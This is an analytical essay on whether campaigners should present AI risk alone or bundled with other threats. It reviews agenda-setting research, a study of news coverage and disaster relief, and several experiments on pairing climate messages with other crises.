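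Zhu counted four of the six relationships between issues as competitive and concluded that competition is the norm. But only two of those four were statistically significant, and the two relationships in the opposite direction were also significant. Zhu also had only 16 polls and filled in the weeks between them by drawing straight lines. More importantly, the polls asked for the most important problem, so one issue could hardly gain without others losing. A better sign of a real limit on attention is Zhu's report that when surveys let people name as many problems as they liked, they named at most four or five on average.

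In a later study with Winson Peng, Zhu used sixty years of American data and allowed for issues that help each other or coexist. Competition still prevailed, according to CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), a notice from their research centre in Hong Kong.

### How the Olympics affect disaster relief

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. American network news covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm, whose victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the evening news had covered a storm that killed 250 people in India. Two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, and relief followed.

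In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002 to test whether such cases are more than coincidence. The networks covered roughly a tenth of these disasters, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance responded to 19 percent.

Comparing disasters that made the news with disasters that didn't would reveal little about whether coverage leads to relief, because the worst disasters get more of both. Officials who have already decided to help may also alert reporters. Eisensee and Strömberg needed something that changed a disaster's coverage but was unrelated to its severity. They found two candidates, the Olympic Games and "news pressure", which is the number of minutes that newscasts gave to their top three segments, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. On the day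 a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson in 1995, those segments took up 16 and a half minutes of a half-hour broadcast.

Economists can use the Olympics as an instrumental variable to test whether news coverage affects disaster relief, because the Games don't make disasters less deadly. If disasters during the Olympics get less coverage and less relief than similar disasters at other times, and if the Games affect relief only through the news, then the drop in coverage must have caused the drop in relief.

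They found that a disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 5 or 6 points less likely to receive relief. When the top three news segments ran 2.4 minutes longer, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. The chance of relief was about 8 points lower in the busiest news period than in the quietest. Ten times as many deaths raised that chance by about 10 points, so a disaster in the busiest period needed almost six times as many deaths to be as likely to receive relief as one in the quietest.

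Dividing the three points of lost relief by the four points of lost coverage gives 0.75, which suggests that a news story raises the chance of relief by roughly 75 points. The paper's main estimate, which combines both measures and controls for deaths, is 68 points, with a standard error of 25, so the true effect could plausibly be as small as 20 points. The Olympics alone imply an effect of more than 100 points, which is impossible and shows how imprecise these estimates are. The 68-point estimate applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news only if little else is happening. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect is unlikely to exceed 16 points, because many victims would get help even without a story and many others would get none regardless.

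The causal claim is fairly convincing because disasters during the Olympics or busy news periods were no more or less severe than others, and the result held without the politically contentious summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984. A big event might still distract officials directly rather than through television. That would matter a lot for a theory of the media but less for the argument about bundling, because one event would have crowded out another either way.

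It is less clear how far the result extends. An ambassador could release up to $25,000 in relief by declaring a disaster, whereas a law on AI takes months and many votes. The Olympics and an earthquake are also separate stories competing for airtime, and the study includes no case in which someone tried to get an earthquake onto the news by presenting it together with something else.

The networks also favored some disasters over others. They covered around 30 percent of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5 percent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages, and the gap grew when the researchers controlled for the number of victims. A disaster in Africa needed about 45 times as many deaths as one in Europe to have the same chance of coverage. The preference for sudden events persists outside the half-hour newscast. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles from 123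 countries, published since 2016, and found that earthquakes, accidents and wildfires still get much more foreign coverage than floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. Coverage also still depends on location. Reuters Institute's *Why some wars don’t make headlines* cites an analysis that found a median of more than 1,600 articles for each civilian killed by conflict in high-income countries, and 17 in low-income ones.

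These results fit well with Hilgartner and Bosk's emphasis on drama. None of the studies looked at AI, but a preference for drama would presumably make it harder for AI risk to get attention, since it so far consists mostly of expert warnings about a catastrophe that has not happened.

### Problems that rise together

Environmental problems often lose news coverage to other problems. Monika Djerf-Pierre's *The Crowding-out Effect* (2012) examined thirty years of environmental reporting on Swedish television. Environmental news shrank when it competed with armed conflicts or economic upheavals, according to Biancalana and Loreti's summary of the study in *Obstacle or Opportunity for the Environment?* (2024). Djerf-Pierre attributed this to many environmental problems being long-term, complex, uncertain and ambiguous. AI risk arguably has all four properties.

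But environmental problems don't seem to crowd out one another. When interest in one kind of environmental problem surged on Swedish public television's main news programme between 1961 and 2010, the programme also covered other kinds more. Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster was about 7 points more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. Zhu mentions a study of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases in which coverage of the different diseases was either unrelated or mutually reinforcing.

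A story about one problem may make coverage of related ones more likely. An editor who has just assigned a reporter to AI-designed pathogens may be more willing to run a piece on pandemics than one on soil erosion. But subjects within the same story can also compete for attention. After the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea in 2014, attention to the ferry's owner displaced attention to the government, the other main target for blame, both in the news and on Twitter.

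Biancalana and Loreti analysed 1,264 environmental articles that Corriere della Sera, Italy's most-read newspaper, published in the first year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The war overshadowed environmental news at first, but not for long. Because Italy relied heavily on Russian gas, journalists could connect the war to energy policy, and when they did, they more often presented the crisis as an opportunity for the environment than as an obstacle. This shows that a war can reduce coverage of a cause at first and later give reporters a reason to write about it, though the evidence comes from one newspaper in a country where the two subjects were unusually closely linked.

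Some campaigners now recommend drawing such links to keep one problem from crowding out another. Covering Climate Now's *Press briefing war and climate change* acknowledges that war pushes climate change down the news agenda, and tells journalists that wars cause emissions and that extreme weather can lead to wars. In March 2026, with the United States and Israel at war with Iran, Kyle Pope, also of Covering Climate Now, argued that war is a climate story and asked why much of the world's media were retreating from climate coverage. Pope (2026), in *A World on Fire Needs More Climate Reporting*, noted that hundreds of newsrooms had joined the group's effort since 2019. If the retreat is as wide as Pope thinks, many editors are not using the link between war and climate change, even though it is real.

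### A larger or more fragmented agenda

Most people no longer get their news from a 22-minute newscast like Zhu's, but greater news capacity may not end the zero-sum competition between issues. Zhu argued in 1992, when CNN was already broadcasting around the clock, that more outlets produce more material but may not cover more issues, and that the audience still has only 24 hours in a day.

An agenda can also change without growing. Researchers distinguish an agenda's capacity (how many issues it holds at once), diversity (how evenly attention is spread over them) and volatility (how fast issues come and go). Suppose 100 people each name one most important problem. In one year, 60 name the economy, 20 name crime and 20 name war. In a later year, 20 people name each of five problems. The usual measure of diversity is entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each problem's share of the answers. It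 rises from 0.95 to 1.61, equivalent to going from 2.6 equally popular problems to 5. Each person still named one problem, so total attention hasn't changed.

Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. In 1995 Maxwell McCombs and Zhu found that answers to the "most important problem" question had become more diverse and more volatile since the 1950s. Jill Edy and Patrick Meirick updated that work in *The Fragmenting Public Agenda* (2018). Their later book, *A Nation Fragmented* (2019), covers 1975 to 2014 and argues that Americans agree less about the country's most important problems than they did in the golden age of broadcast news.

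News coverage can also widen the public agenda. Meirick and Edy (2019), in *Consensus without focus*, point out that people learn from the news about problems beyond their own experience, so coverage can add shared concerns instead of narrowing them to a few. This is an objection to a strictly zero-sum theory. But a wider agenda may not make it easier for government to act. Meirick and Edy (2022), in *Beyond polarization and priming*, found that Americans trusted their government less when the public agenda was more diverse. This is a correlation, and distrust might just as easily have made the agenda more diverse.

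Media fragmentation weakens one reason for bundling catastrophes, which is to share limited news coverage. A group concerned only with AI can now reach interested people through its own newsletter or podcast without waiting for front-page coverage. But it may find it harder to get everyone else to think about AI in the same week, and legislators may notice the issue only when many people are thinking about it at once.

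### One slot for several threats

A story that combines several threats might be published when none of them would have been covered alone, or it might split space that one of them would have had anyway. Suppose an editor has a 10 percent chance of running a 900-word article on AI risk, and a 30 percent chance of running a 900-word article on AI risk and two connected threats, with 300 words for each. The joint article triples the chance that AI risk is covered but cuts its space to a third, so its expected coverage is 90 words either way.

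Whether several short mentions are better than one full article depends on how much a short mention can achieve. Eisensee and Strömberg counted a disaster as covered if it appeared in even one story, and 85 percent of the disasters that made the news did so on only one day. Such brief coverage could still affect relief, probably because people already understand what a flood is and what its victims need. AI risk takes more explaining, so a 300-word mention of it is probably worth less than a third of a full article, although no one has measured this.

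Zhu's model implies that joint stories would help some problems at the expense of others. In the earlier example, the deficit settled at 10 percent and the war at 40. If the news adds ten stories a week that each count fully towards both, the deficit ends up at 14.3 percent and the war at 35.7, even though there is now more coverage of the war. Ten extra stories about the deficit alone would have taken it to 16.7 percent. So the less-covered problem does best with stories of its own, but gains from joint ones if those are all it can get. (Joint stories that explain how one problem worsens the other might do better, as the recession did.)

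For *Are Journalists Reporting the ‘Global Polycrisis’?*, Mocatta, Saville and colleagues (2024) surveyed 744 journalists and interviewed 74 on behalf of the Earth Journalism Network, which supports environmental reporters. In the survey, 47 percent said they had never used the term "global polycrisis" or a similar concept in the past year, and about a fifth said they had done so once or twice. Yet 68 percent reported at least some support in their newsrooms for covering connected crises.

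In interviews, journalists blamed short deadlines, word limits and segment lengths. One in Costa Rica said that explaining the term would waste "three or four paragraphs", which an editor would refuse to print. Some also worried that linking crises would blur concepts that audiences had only just grasped, such as climate change. Mocatta and colleagues add that sharply focused reports on one issue tend to attract larger audiences, though their study did not measure audiences.

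The journalists had more success with a single concrete link. One in Uganda described reporting that higher temperatures had let mosquitoes breed in new areas, which increased local malaria and affected the income of families who fell ill. Others spread the connections over a series. An American journalist's managers doubted there was enough material for a weekly climate series, but connecting climate to other subjects kept it going. In that newsroom, bundling created additional slots for coverage. The evidence is anecdotal, since the researchers asked journalists about their work and did not count what they published.

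When asked which angles they would use to report on connected crises, 88 percent of the surveyed journalists chose environment and climate, 58 percent public health and 35 percent geopolitics. The climate figure is probably inflated, because the researchers had excluded anyone who never covered climate or the environment. The nine angles listed did not include AI. If the answers predict what such reporters would write, a story covering AI alongside other crises would usually focus on climate and mention AI in a later paragraph.

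Politicians have similar reasons to keep problems separate. Zhu quotes the political scientist Robert Eyestone's observation that politicians "often prefer to deal with one problem at a time", for reasons including publicity, simplicity and lack of resources. But a complex bill can still save time. Congress was already going to debate the defence bill that contained the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, so the act's supporters did not need to find separate time on the calendar for any of the catastrophes it covers.

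## Experiments in which one message names several crises

Covid and the war in Ukraine competed with climate change for attention whether or not anyone mentioned them together. A campaigner deciding whether to bring up a second threat needs to know how an audience reacts to hearing about both. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to read different versions of a message. In a large sample the groups will be much alike, so if they then answer the same question differently, the message is probably the cause.

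Suppose a campaigner wants support for action on threat A and might also mention threat B. Let S(0) be the level of support among people who read about neither threat, S(A) the level among people who read only about A, S(B) the level among people who read only about B, and S(AB) the level among people who read about both. The effect of bundling is

S(AB) − S(A),

because the campaigner was going to talk about A anyway. The difference S(AB) − S(B) tells us something else, namely what A adds to a message about B. And S(B) − S(0) tells us how B affects support for action on A when nobody mentions A. Experiments on climate change have measured versions of all three, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

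### A climate message with and without a second crisis

*The climate crisis, policy distraction and support for fuel taxation* (Genschel, Limberg and Seelkopf, 2024) reports the most direct test, a priming experiment run in April 2022 on more than 21,000 people in 17 European countries. A prime is a short text that brings a subject to mind just before a question. Everyone then answered the same question, whether they supported or opposed "taxes on fossil fuels for heating, transport and production". The question did not mention climate change.

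One group read a generic sentence, and 28 percent of them supported the taxes. A second group read a short statement about climate change, and support was about 40 percent. A third read about climate change and also that its effects might be far off and might never come, which brought support down only slightly, to 37 percent. The last two groups read about climate change and either Covid or "Russian military aggression", and in both of them support was roughly 30 percent. (The researchers had planned to use only Covid, but Russia invaded Ukraine after they had piloted the survey.)

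S(AB) − S(A) was about −10 percentage points, so naming a second crisis removed most of the 12-point gain from the climate message. Support was still about the same as in the group that read the generic sentence, and did not fall below it. A campaigner would therefore lose by using the bundled message only if the alternative was to talk about climate change alone.

Views on when fuel taxes should rise followed the same pattern. People who had read only about climate change wanted the increase sooner, even if the text described the damage as distant and uncertain. Mentioning Covid or Russia as well removed nearly all of that effect.

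This is the best evidence that bundling can do harm. The sample was large, and the result was similar for men and women, for city and country dwellers, and for people who trusted their government and people who didn't. But the experiment measured support for one kind of tax, not attention or worry. Genschel and colleagues inferred from the levels of support that the second crisis drew people's attention away from the climate, which they call "policy distraction".

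### Why the gain disappeared

Genschel and colleagues found that mentioning Russia did no more damage than mentioning Covid, and that it did not do the most damage among poorer people. Both patterns would be expected if money explained the results instead, because the war had raised energy prices and a fuel tax would raise them further. Mentioning Covid also had no greater effect on older people, who were in more danger from the virus, and mentioning Russia had no greater effect in countries closer to Moscow.

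The details of the second crisis therefore seem to have mattered little. But Covid and the war were both under way in April 2022, and people were used to hearing about them as emergencies. A threat that has not yet happened, such as an asteroid impact or an engineered virus, might distract people less. By the same reasoning, AI risk might lose more attention than climate change did if a speaker mentions it alongside a war.

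The wording of the primes may also have contributed. The researchers described the other crises "in relation to the climate crisis" instead of independently of it, partly to make these texts comparable with the one about distant and uncertain damage. King's College London's summary of the study, *Short-term priorities can 'crowd out' support for climate policies* (2024), calls the mentions of Covid and Russia "addendums" that people read after the information about the climate. An addendum like this can also suggest that the first problem is less urgent. For example, a speaker who says that AI may be dangerous but the next pandemic could come first makes AI seem less urgent, while one who says that AI and pandemics could each kill millions of people treats them as equals. If making the climate seem less urgent caused some of the 10-point loss, a neutral list would do less harm than this experiment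 suggests.

A third possibility is that the second crisis obscured the reason for the tax. The climate message raised support by about the same amount whether or not people already considered climate change one of their country's most pressing issues. People who already did hardly needed a reminder that it matters, so Genschel and colleagues concluded that much of the effect came from connecting climate change to fuel taxes. Because a fuel tax does nothing about a virus, mentioning Covid may have weakened that connection.

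If this is right, the effect should be smaller when the connection is already obvious. The researchers asked about "fuel taxes" rather than "carbon taxes" because the word "carbon" would have reminded everyone of the climate. The climate message also had twice as large an effect in countries where relatively few people named the environment as a top issue. A proposal to license developers of advanced AI already mentions the technology it would control. A message about AI risk might therefore raise support for it by less than 12 points, and adding a second threat to the message would have less of a gain to remove. This is an inference from a tax on petrol and heating, and an experiment on AI policy could easily contradict it.

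The study also had no group that read only about Covid or only about Russia, so S(B) is unknown. This matters for explaining the result. We can measure whether two messages together do something different from the sum of their separate effects by calculating the interaction

S(AB) − S(A) − S(B) + S(0).

With the figures from the experiment, the interaction is 30 − 40 − S(B) + 28, or 18 − S(B). If reading only about Covid would have left support at 28 percent, the interaction is −10, and adding Covid cancelled most of the climate message's effect. If reading only about Covid would have cut support to 18 percent, the interaction is zero, and the climate message would still have raised support by the full 12 points, from 18 to 30 percent.

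Bundling reduces the campaigner's effect by 10 points in both cases. But the campaigner can't prevent the audience from seeing a news report about Covid just before a talk about the climate. If they had seen one, the talk would achieve almost nothing in the first case and as much as ever in the second.

### Other crises in the background

Rinscheid and Koos (2023) came closer to measuring S(B) − S(0) in *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans’ willingness to support climate measures*. They surveyed 5,438 Germans in the same month as the fuel tax experiment, and their results seem at first to contradict that experiment's findings.

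Participants in one experiment imagined one of four situations in the coming autumn. In the first, the war in Ukraine had intensified, Russia had stopped all deliveries of raw materials and prices had risen drastically. In the second, a new coronavirus variant had led the government to restrict personal freedom in all areas of life. The third combined both crises, and in the fourth the war was over and the pandemic was mostly under control. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how willing they were to bear higher costs to limit climate change and how willing they were to give up personal freedoms to limit it.

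People who imagined both the war and the pandemic were slightly more willing to bear costs and give up freedoms than people who imagined neither. Their willingness was 0.13 points higher for costs and 0.22 points higher for freedoms, or about 0.07 and 0.12 standard deviations. The difference for costs was only just statistically significant. Imagining the war alone made no significant difference. Imagining the pandemic alone had nearly the same effect as imagining both, so adding the war did not reduce the pandemic's effect.

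Rinscheid and Koos see this as evidence that a crisis can be an opportunity for climate policy. One mechanism they suggest is that worry about one threat spreads to others. A simpler possibility is that driving less feels like a small sacrifice to someone who has just imagined months of restrictions on every part of life. That would explain why the pandemic scenario affected people's willingness to give up freedoms, while the war scenario, with its high prices, did not make them more willing to pay. The effect of the pandemic scenario was clearest among people who trusted the government or were strongly concerned about the climate, so it may have done little to persuade sceptics.

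The two experiments probably produced different results because they asked different questions. Rinscheid and Koos asked everyone what they would accept in order to limit climate change, so the question included the reason for the sacrifice. Genschel and colleagues asked about fuel taxes without giving a reason, so people had to remember or work out what the taxes had to do with the climate. A second crisis could interfere with that step, which people in the first experiment didn't have to take. If so, a speaker who mentions several threats could lose less support for a measure by restating its purpose when asking people to back it.

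The German experiment did not test the effect of presenting climate change as one of several crises, because none of its four scenarios mentioned climate change. Its comparison group imagined an unusually good autumn, whereas a real audience in 2022 would already have had both the war and the pandemic on its mind. No group answered the questions without imagining anything.

### Adding climate change to a message about Covid

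A speaker can also use a familiar crisis to explain a less familiar one, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists did when it compared climate change to nuclear weapons. *The politics of intersecting crises* (Bergquist, De Roche and colleagues, 2022) reports four tests of such a comparison, two in the United States and two in Canada, between May 2020 and mid-2021.

The control group read that Covid had spread slowly at first and then much faster, and that governments could have saved lives by acting sooner. The other participants read the same text, followed by two paragraphs on how carbon pollution was also growing exponentially and would cause heat waves, droughts and floods, and how governments could still avoid the worst by "flattening the climate curve". Some of these participants also saw pictures illustrating exponential growth, but the pictures made no detectable difference.

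Worry about climate change rose significantly in two of the four surveys and slightly or not at all in the other two. The pooled average increase was 0.085 standard deviations (standard error 0.035). That is about as large as the fall in climate worry that D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found after the invasion of Ukraine.

The experiment compared S(AB) with S(B), since everyone read about Covid and only some people also read about the climate. It shows that people can take in a warning about climate change right after a reminder of a pandemic that was dominating the news. It can't show that the comparison with Covid helped, because two paragraphs about droughts and floods might have raised worry as much or more on their own. To find out, the researchers would have needed a group that read only those paragraphs.

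Someone warning about AI could similarly start with a danger the audience already accepts, such as a pandemic, and then explain how AI resembles it. The Covid experiment gives some reason to think this would raise worry about AI more than talking about pandemics alone, but no reason to prefer it to talking about AI alone.

### Remedies in one package

In 2021 Bergquist and colleagues tested whether people wanted governments to include climate measures in Covid economic recovery packages. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two packages whose contents vary at random. If people choose 55 percent of the packages that contain money for clean energy and 45 percent of those that contain no infrastructure spending, the clean energy money must be responsible for the 10-point difference, because everything else in the packages varies at random. Researchers can estimate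 the effect of every other element in the same way from the same choices.

Each participant compared three pairs of packages that varied in their climate measures, infrastructure, help for individuals, help for businesses and total cost. The table shows by how many percentage points some of the elements changed the chance that people chose a package, compared with having no measure of that kind.

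| Element | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must cut pollution to receive aid | +11 | +18 |
| Retraining for workers in polluting industries | +10 | +13 |
| No aid for oil, coal and gas companies | +6 | +9 |
| Investment in clean energy | +10 | +17 |
| Investment in clean transport | +10 | +14 |
| Investment in roads, bridges and tunnels | +9 | +10 |
| Investment in fossil fuel power plants | +5 | −1 (not significant) |

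Every climate measure made packages more popular on average, and none significantly reduced support among Republicans or among Canadians on the right. Requiring companies to cut pollution appealed to Republicans almost as much as to Democrats, but refusing aid to fossil fuel companies appealed only to Democrats.

Participants also rated each package from 0 to 100. The researchers used these ratings to predict support for a cheap package with no climate or infrastructure measures, and for the most expensive package with a pollution requirement and clean energy investment. Predicted support for the second was about 12 points higher in the United States and 14 points higher in Canada, although it cost six times as much.

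Those figures don't measure the popularity of adding climate policy alone, because the more expensive package also included infrastructure spending, which people like. In the United States, including roads and bridges raised the chance that people would choose a package almost as much as including clean energy did, so a package with a pollution requirement and new roads might have scored nearly as well. The ratings also measure support for the whole package, so someone who gave it 80 points may have cared mostly about the monthly payments for people who had lost their jobs.

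The experiment shows that climate measures did not sink a Covid package. It doesn't show whether a Covid package helps climate measures, which is what a climate campaigner would want to know. Bergquist and colleagues cite a 2020 study closer to that question, in which Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found that Americans liked climate policy better when it came with economic and social policies. Together the two studies suggest that packaging can help both climate measures and the policies packaged with them, at least if people like what is in the package.

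The usual explanation is compensation, meaning that people accept a measure they dislike, such as a tax, because the package also contains something they want. Complexity can weaken this effect. A voter who can't weigh twenty measures at once may judge the package by the one that stands out most, and a new tax stands out more than a subsidy. Suppose a tax alone lowers support for a proposal by 20 points and a subsidy alone raises it by 20. If people added these up, a package with both would leave support unchanged. If the tax still lowers support by 15 points within a long package but the subsidy raises it by only 10, support falls by 5. The subsidy would still compensate for part of the tax's effect, but a supporter of the tax would need a larger subsidy to offset it fully.

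The Covid conjoint experiment is weak evidence about the effects of complexity. Each package had an entry under the same five headings, though some entries were "none", and people saw the two packages side by side. A real bill can run to hundreds of pages, and its opponents choose which parts to publicize on television.

Genschel and colleagues' own experiment counts against naming a second crisis, but they still advise politicians to "fuse" climate change with another emergency when it threatens to distract the public. Politicians would do this by explaining how the same policy would help with both. A tax on fossil fuels, for instance, could reduce Europe's dependence on Russian gas as well as its emissions. The European Union has already done something similar with REPowerEU, its plan for ending that dependence. The advice is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it, because none of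 the messages explained such a link.

A campaigner for AI safety could follow the same advice by supporting, for example, rules on screening synthetic DNA orders, which would make it harder to build a dangerous virus with or without AI. A shared remedy for AI risk and climate change would be harder to find, so a package containing both would have to rely on compensation.

### One policy with two possible reasons

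*How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, a 2026 discussion paper by Lindahl, Engström and colleagues, separately tested the two reasons that Genschel and colleagues suggested combining. The researchers surveyed 12,325 people in Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. Everyone rated the same three EU proposals, for more renewable energy, better energy efficiency and a minimum energy tax. Half first read that the war in Ukraine had caused energy shortages and high prices, making it important to secure future supplies. The other half read that floods and droughts had caused food shortages and high prices, making it important to avoid further climate change.

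The researchers expected the energy argument to win more support than the climate argument, but the difference was not significant. Average support on a seven-point scale was 4.79 after the energy argument and 4.76 after the climate argument.

That average combines changes in opposite directions. The survey also asked people which of several crises had most changed how they looked at their future. Compared with the energy argument, the climate argument raised support by 0.24 points among people who chose the climate crisis. It lowered support by 0.17 points among those who chose immigration and by 0.32 among those who chose the financial crisis. Support did not differ significantly between the two arguments among people who chose Covid or the energy crisis.

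The average effect is the sum of these group effects, each multiplied by the group's share of the sample:

(0.242 × 0.24) + (0.174 × 0.09) + (0.172 × 0) − (0.199 × 0.17) − (0.213 × 0.32) ≈ −0.03.

The terms are for the climate, energy, Covid, immigration and financial groups, in that order. They nearly cancel here, but might not elsewhere. If the climate group had been 50% larger and the financial group correspondingly smaller, the climate argument would have come out slightly ahead.

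Lindahl and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that people respond best to an argument that matches the crisis they care about most. The energy group doesn't fit this explanation very well. If anything, its members who read the climate argument supported the proposals slightly more than those who read the energy argument. Group sizes also differed between the two halves of the sample. The financial group made up about 22 percent of those who read the energy argument and 20 percent of those who read the climate argument, a bigger gap than chance would usually produce. If people chose their most important crisis after reading the argument, it may have influenced some of their choices, which would make the group comparisons less reliable.

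Everyone in this experiment read only one of the two arguments. Without a group that read neither, we can't tell whether the climate argument put off people worried about the economy or the energy argument attracted them. We also don't know what a message containing both would have done. It might have given each group a reason to agree, but also something to object to.

The result is still a reason not to judge a bundle only by its average effect. If a speaker adds climate change to a warning about AI and average support stays the same, the speaker may have gained some people who care about the climate and lost others who associate it with a political party they dislike. That could matter a great deal to a campaign that needs votes from both parties. The idea that audiences for AI warnings would divide this way is a guess based on European views of energy policy.

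### What the experiments compared

The table shows what each experiment compared. Only Genschel and colleagues tested a message about climate change and a second crisis against one about climate change alone.

| Study | Bundle or scenario | Comparison | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genschel and colleagues | Text on climate change and either Covid or Russia | Text on climate change alone | Support for fuel taxes | About 10 percentage points lower |
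| Rinscheid and Koos | Imagined war and pandemic both getting worse | Imagined war over and pandemic mostly contained | Willingness to bear costs, or give up freedoms, for the climate | 0.13 and 0.22 points higher out of 7 |
| Bergquist and colleagues, texts | Text on Covid and climate change | Text on Covid alone | Worry about climate change | 0.085 standard deviations higher |
| Bergquist and colleagues, packages | Covid package with climate and infrastructure measures | Cheaper Covid package with neither | Support for the package | 12 points higher (US) and 14 (Canada) out of 100 |
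| Lindahl and colleagues | None; climate argument only | Energy security argument only | Support for energy policies | No significant average difference |

These results are compatible. Suppose support for a climate measure is 28 percent among people who have read nothing or only about Covid, 40 percent among people who have read only about the climate, and 30 percent among people who have read about both. Then reading about Covid alone doesn't lower support, much as Rinscheid and Koos found. Adding the climate to a message about Covid raises support slightly, as Bergquist and colleagues found for worry. Adding Covid to a message about the climate lowers support by 10 points, as it did in the fuel tax experiment. The studies measured different outcomes, so this doesn't prove that the same mechanism produced all their results, but the other two results don't refute the fuel tax result.

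The fuel tax experiment is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to talk about AI risk alone or as one of several threats, because it compared naming one crisis with naming more than one. But it is a single experiment about a different threat and an unpopular tax, and its wording may have made the second crisis seem more urgent than the first.

### An experiment on AI that could settle the question

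None of these experiments mentioned AI risk. A good test of bundling for AI would randomly assign people to read one of six texts:

1. an unrelated text;
2. a warning about AI, with neutral material added to make it as long as the combined texts;
3. a warning about pandemics, also with neutral material;
4. both warnings, presented as equally serious;
5. both warnings, with an explanation of how AI could help someone design a virus;
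6. both warnings, with pandemics described as the more urgent problem.

Everyone would then say whether they supported a measure such as compulsory safety tests before a company releases a powerful AI system. Comparing the fourth text with the second would show the effect of bundling. The third text would supply the S(B) that the fuel tax experiment lacked. If only the sixth text reduced support, the cause would be demotion, which speakers could avoid through careful wording. If the fifth text produced more support than the fourth, that would favour explaining how crises are connected over simply listing them.

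Half of each group should see a question that states the purpose of the safety tests, and the other half should see one that doesn't. If bundling did harm only when the question left out the purpose, that would support the explanation above for the difference between the German and the 17-country results. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with nuclear war and climate change in place of pandemics, so that the result doesn't depend on one pairing.

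In these texts, the warning about AI stays the same length when the second threat is added. A real speaker with ten minutes would have to shorten it. A further version should therefore fix the total number of words, so that each added threat shortens the warning about AI. If support fell only in this version, the cause would be the shorter explanation of AI, and a speaker with more time could mention other threats without losing support.

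Besides support for a policy, the researchers should measure worry about each threat separately. They should also measure attention by offering people a choice of articles to read next and recording which one they open. They should contact people again a month later, because the effect of a short text may fade within days.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If about 40 percent of people support the measure after reading about AI alone, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point fall. For the same chance of detecting a 3-point fall, they would need about 4,100 in each group, or nearly 25,000 in all.

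Even a survey of that size would not show whether bundling attracts new listeners, because participants read whatever text the researchers give them. People choose which talks to attend, and a talk on AI and pandemics may attract some who would never go to one on AI alone. An organisation could test this by inviting a random half of its mailing list to a talk on AI and the other half to a talk on both subjects, then counting how many people from each half attend and how many later write to a legislator about AI.

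## Whether a list of threats adds up or averages out

A speaker who has persuaded a committee that an engineered pandemic would be terrible might wonder whether to mention solar storms, which are also a real danger. Whether this strengthens the case depends on how people combine several threats into one judgement. If they add, even a minor threat makes the list more alarming, but if they average, a weaker threat makes it less alarming.

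### Two ways to combine threats

Let s₁, s₂ and so on be how serious a listener considers each of n threats, from 0 to 10, and let J be how serious the listener considers the list as a whole. A listener who adds arrives at

J = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ,

and one who averages arrives at

J = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

If the listener rates the pandemic 9, AI 7 and a solar storm 2, adding the ratings gives 18, twice the pandemic's own rating, while averaging them gives 6, a third less than it.

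Listeners also start with an opinion, which averaging models often count as one more item. The last column of the table assumes that the listener's initial opinion is 0 and carries as much weight as one threat, so the pandemic alone scores (0 + 9) / 2 = 4.5.

| Threats named | Adding | Averaging | Averaging from a starting opinion of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Pandemic and AI | 16 | 8 | 5.3 |
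| Pandemic, AI and solar storm | 18 | 6 | 4.5 |

A new threat raises an average only if it scores higher than the average so far. For the listener who started at 0, adding AI therefore strengthens the warning, and adding the solar storm cancels that gain. So even if people average, a second serious threat might strengthen a warning to an unconcerned audience.

These figures all describe the list as a whole, but the listener still gives AI a 7 in every row. A low average would matter most to an AI safety campaigner if the audience had to accept or reject the whole list, for example by voting on a bill that covered all three threats.

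### Irrelevant information

In a 1975 experiment by James Shanteau, participants knew that one box held 70 percent white beads and 30 percent red, and that another held the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, and participants estimated the chance that it was the mostly white one. After two white beads, their average estimate was 69 percent. The next two beads, one white and one red, cancel out as evidence, but the estimate fell to 64 percent. It fell to 61 percent after another white and red pair. The correct answer was about 84 percent each time.

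In what psychologists call the dilution effect, uninformative evidence weakens the influence of informative evidence. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley demonstrated it in 1981 with predictions about people. For instance, someone told that a student studies 30 hours a week may expect high grades, but expect lower grades after also learning the student's favourite colour.

Averaging would explain this, but there are other explanations. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that the irrelevant facts in the 1981 study made the person seem a less typical member of the category. They found that dilution can disappear or even reverse, depending on how typical the added facts are. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to the ordinary assumption that people mention things because they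 are relevant.

These experiments apply more directly to padding, such as an anecdote about how astronomers name asteroids, than to solar storms, which are relevant to a talk about catastrophes. We need other experiments to find out what a relevant but weaker item does.

### The presenter's paradox

*The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) compared people who chose what to offer with people who judged a single version of the offer. In one study, 25 of 29 government employees preferred to punish littering with a $750 fine and two hours of community service rather than the fine alone. But when 112 students each saw only one of the two penalties, the combination got a lower severity rating than the fine alone (5.22 versus 5.83 on a seven-point scale). The employees seem to have added the severity of the two parts, while the students averaged it.

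The same pattern appeared with hotels. Students would pay about $109 a night for a hotel that advertised a five-star pool, but only $92 if it also advertised a three-star restaurant. When the restaurant also had five stars, people offered slightly more than for the pool alone, but that test had only 19 participants and the difference was not significant.

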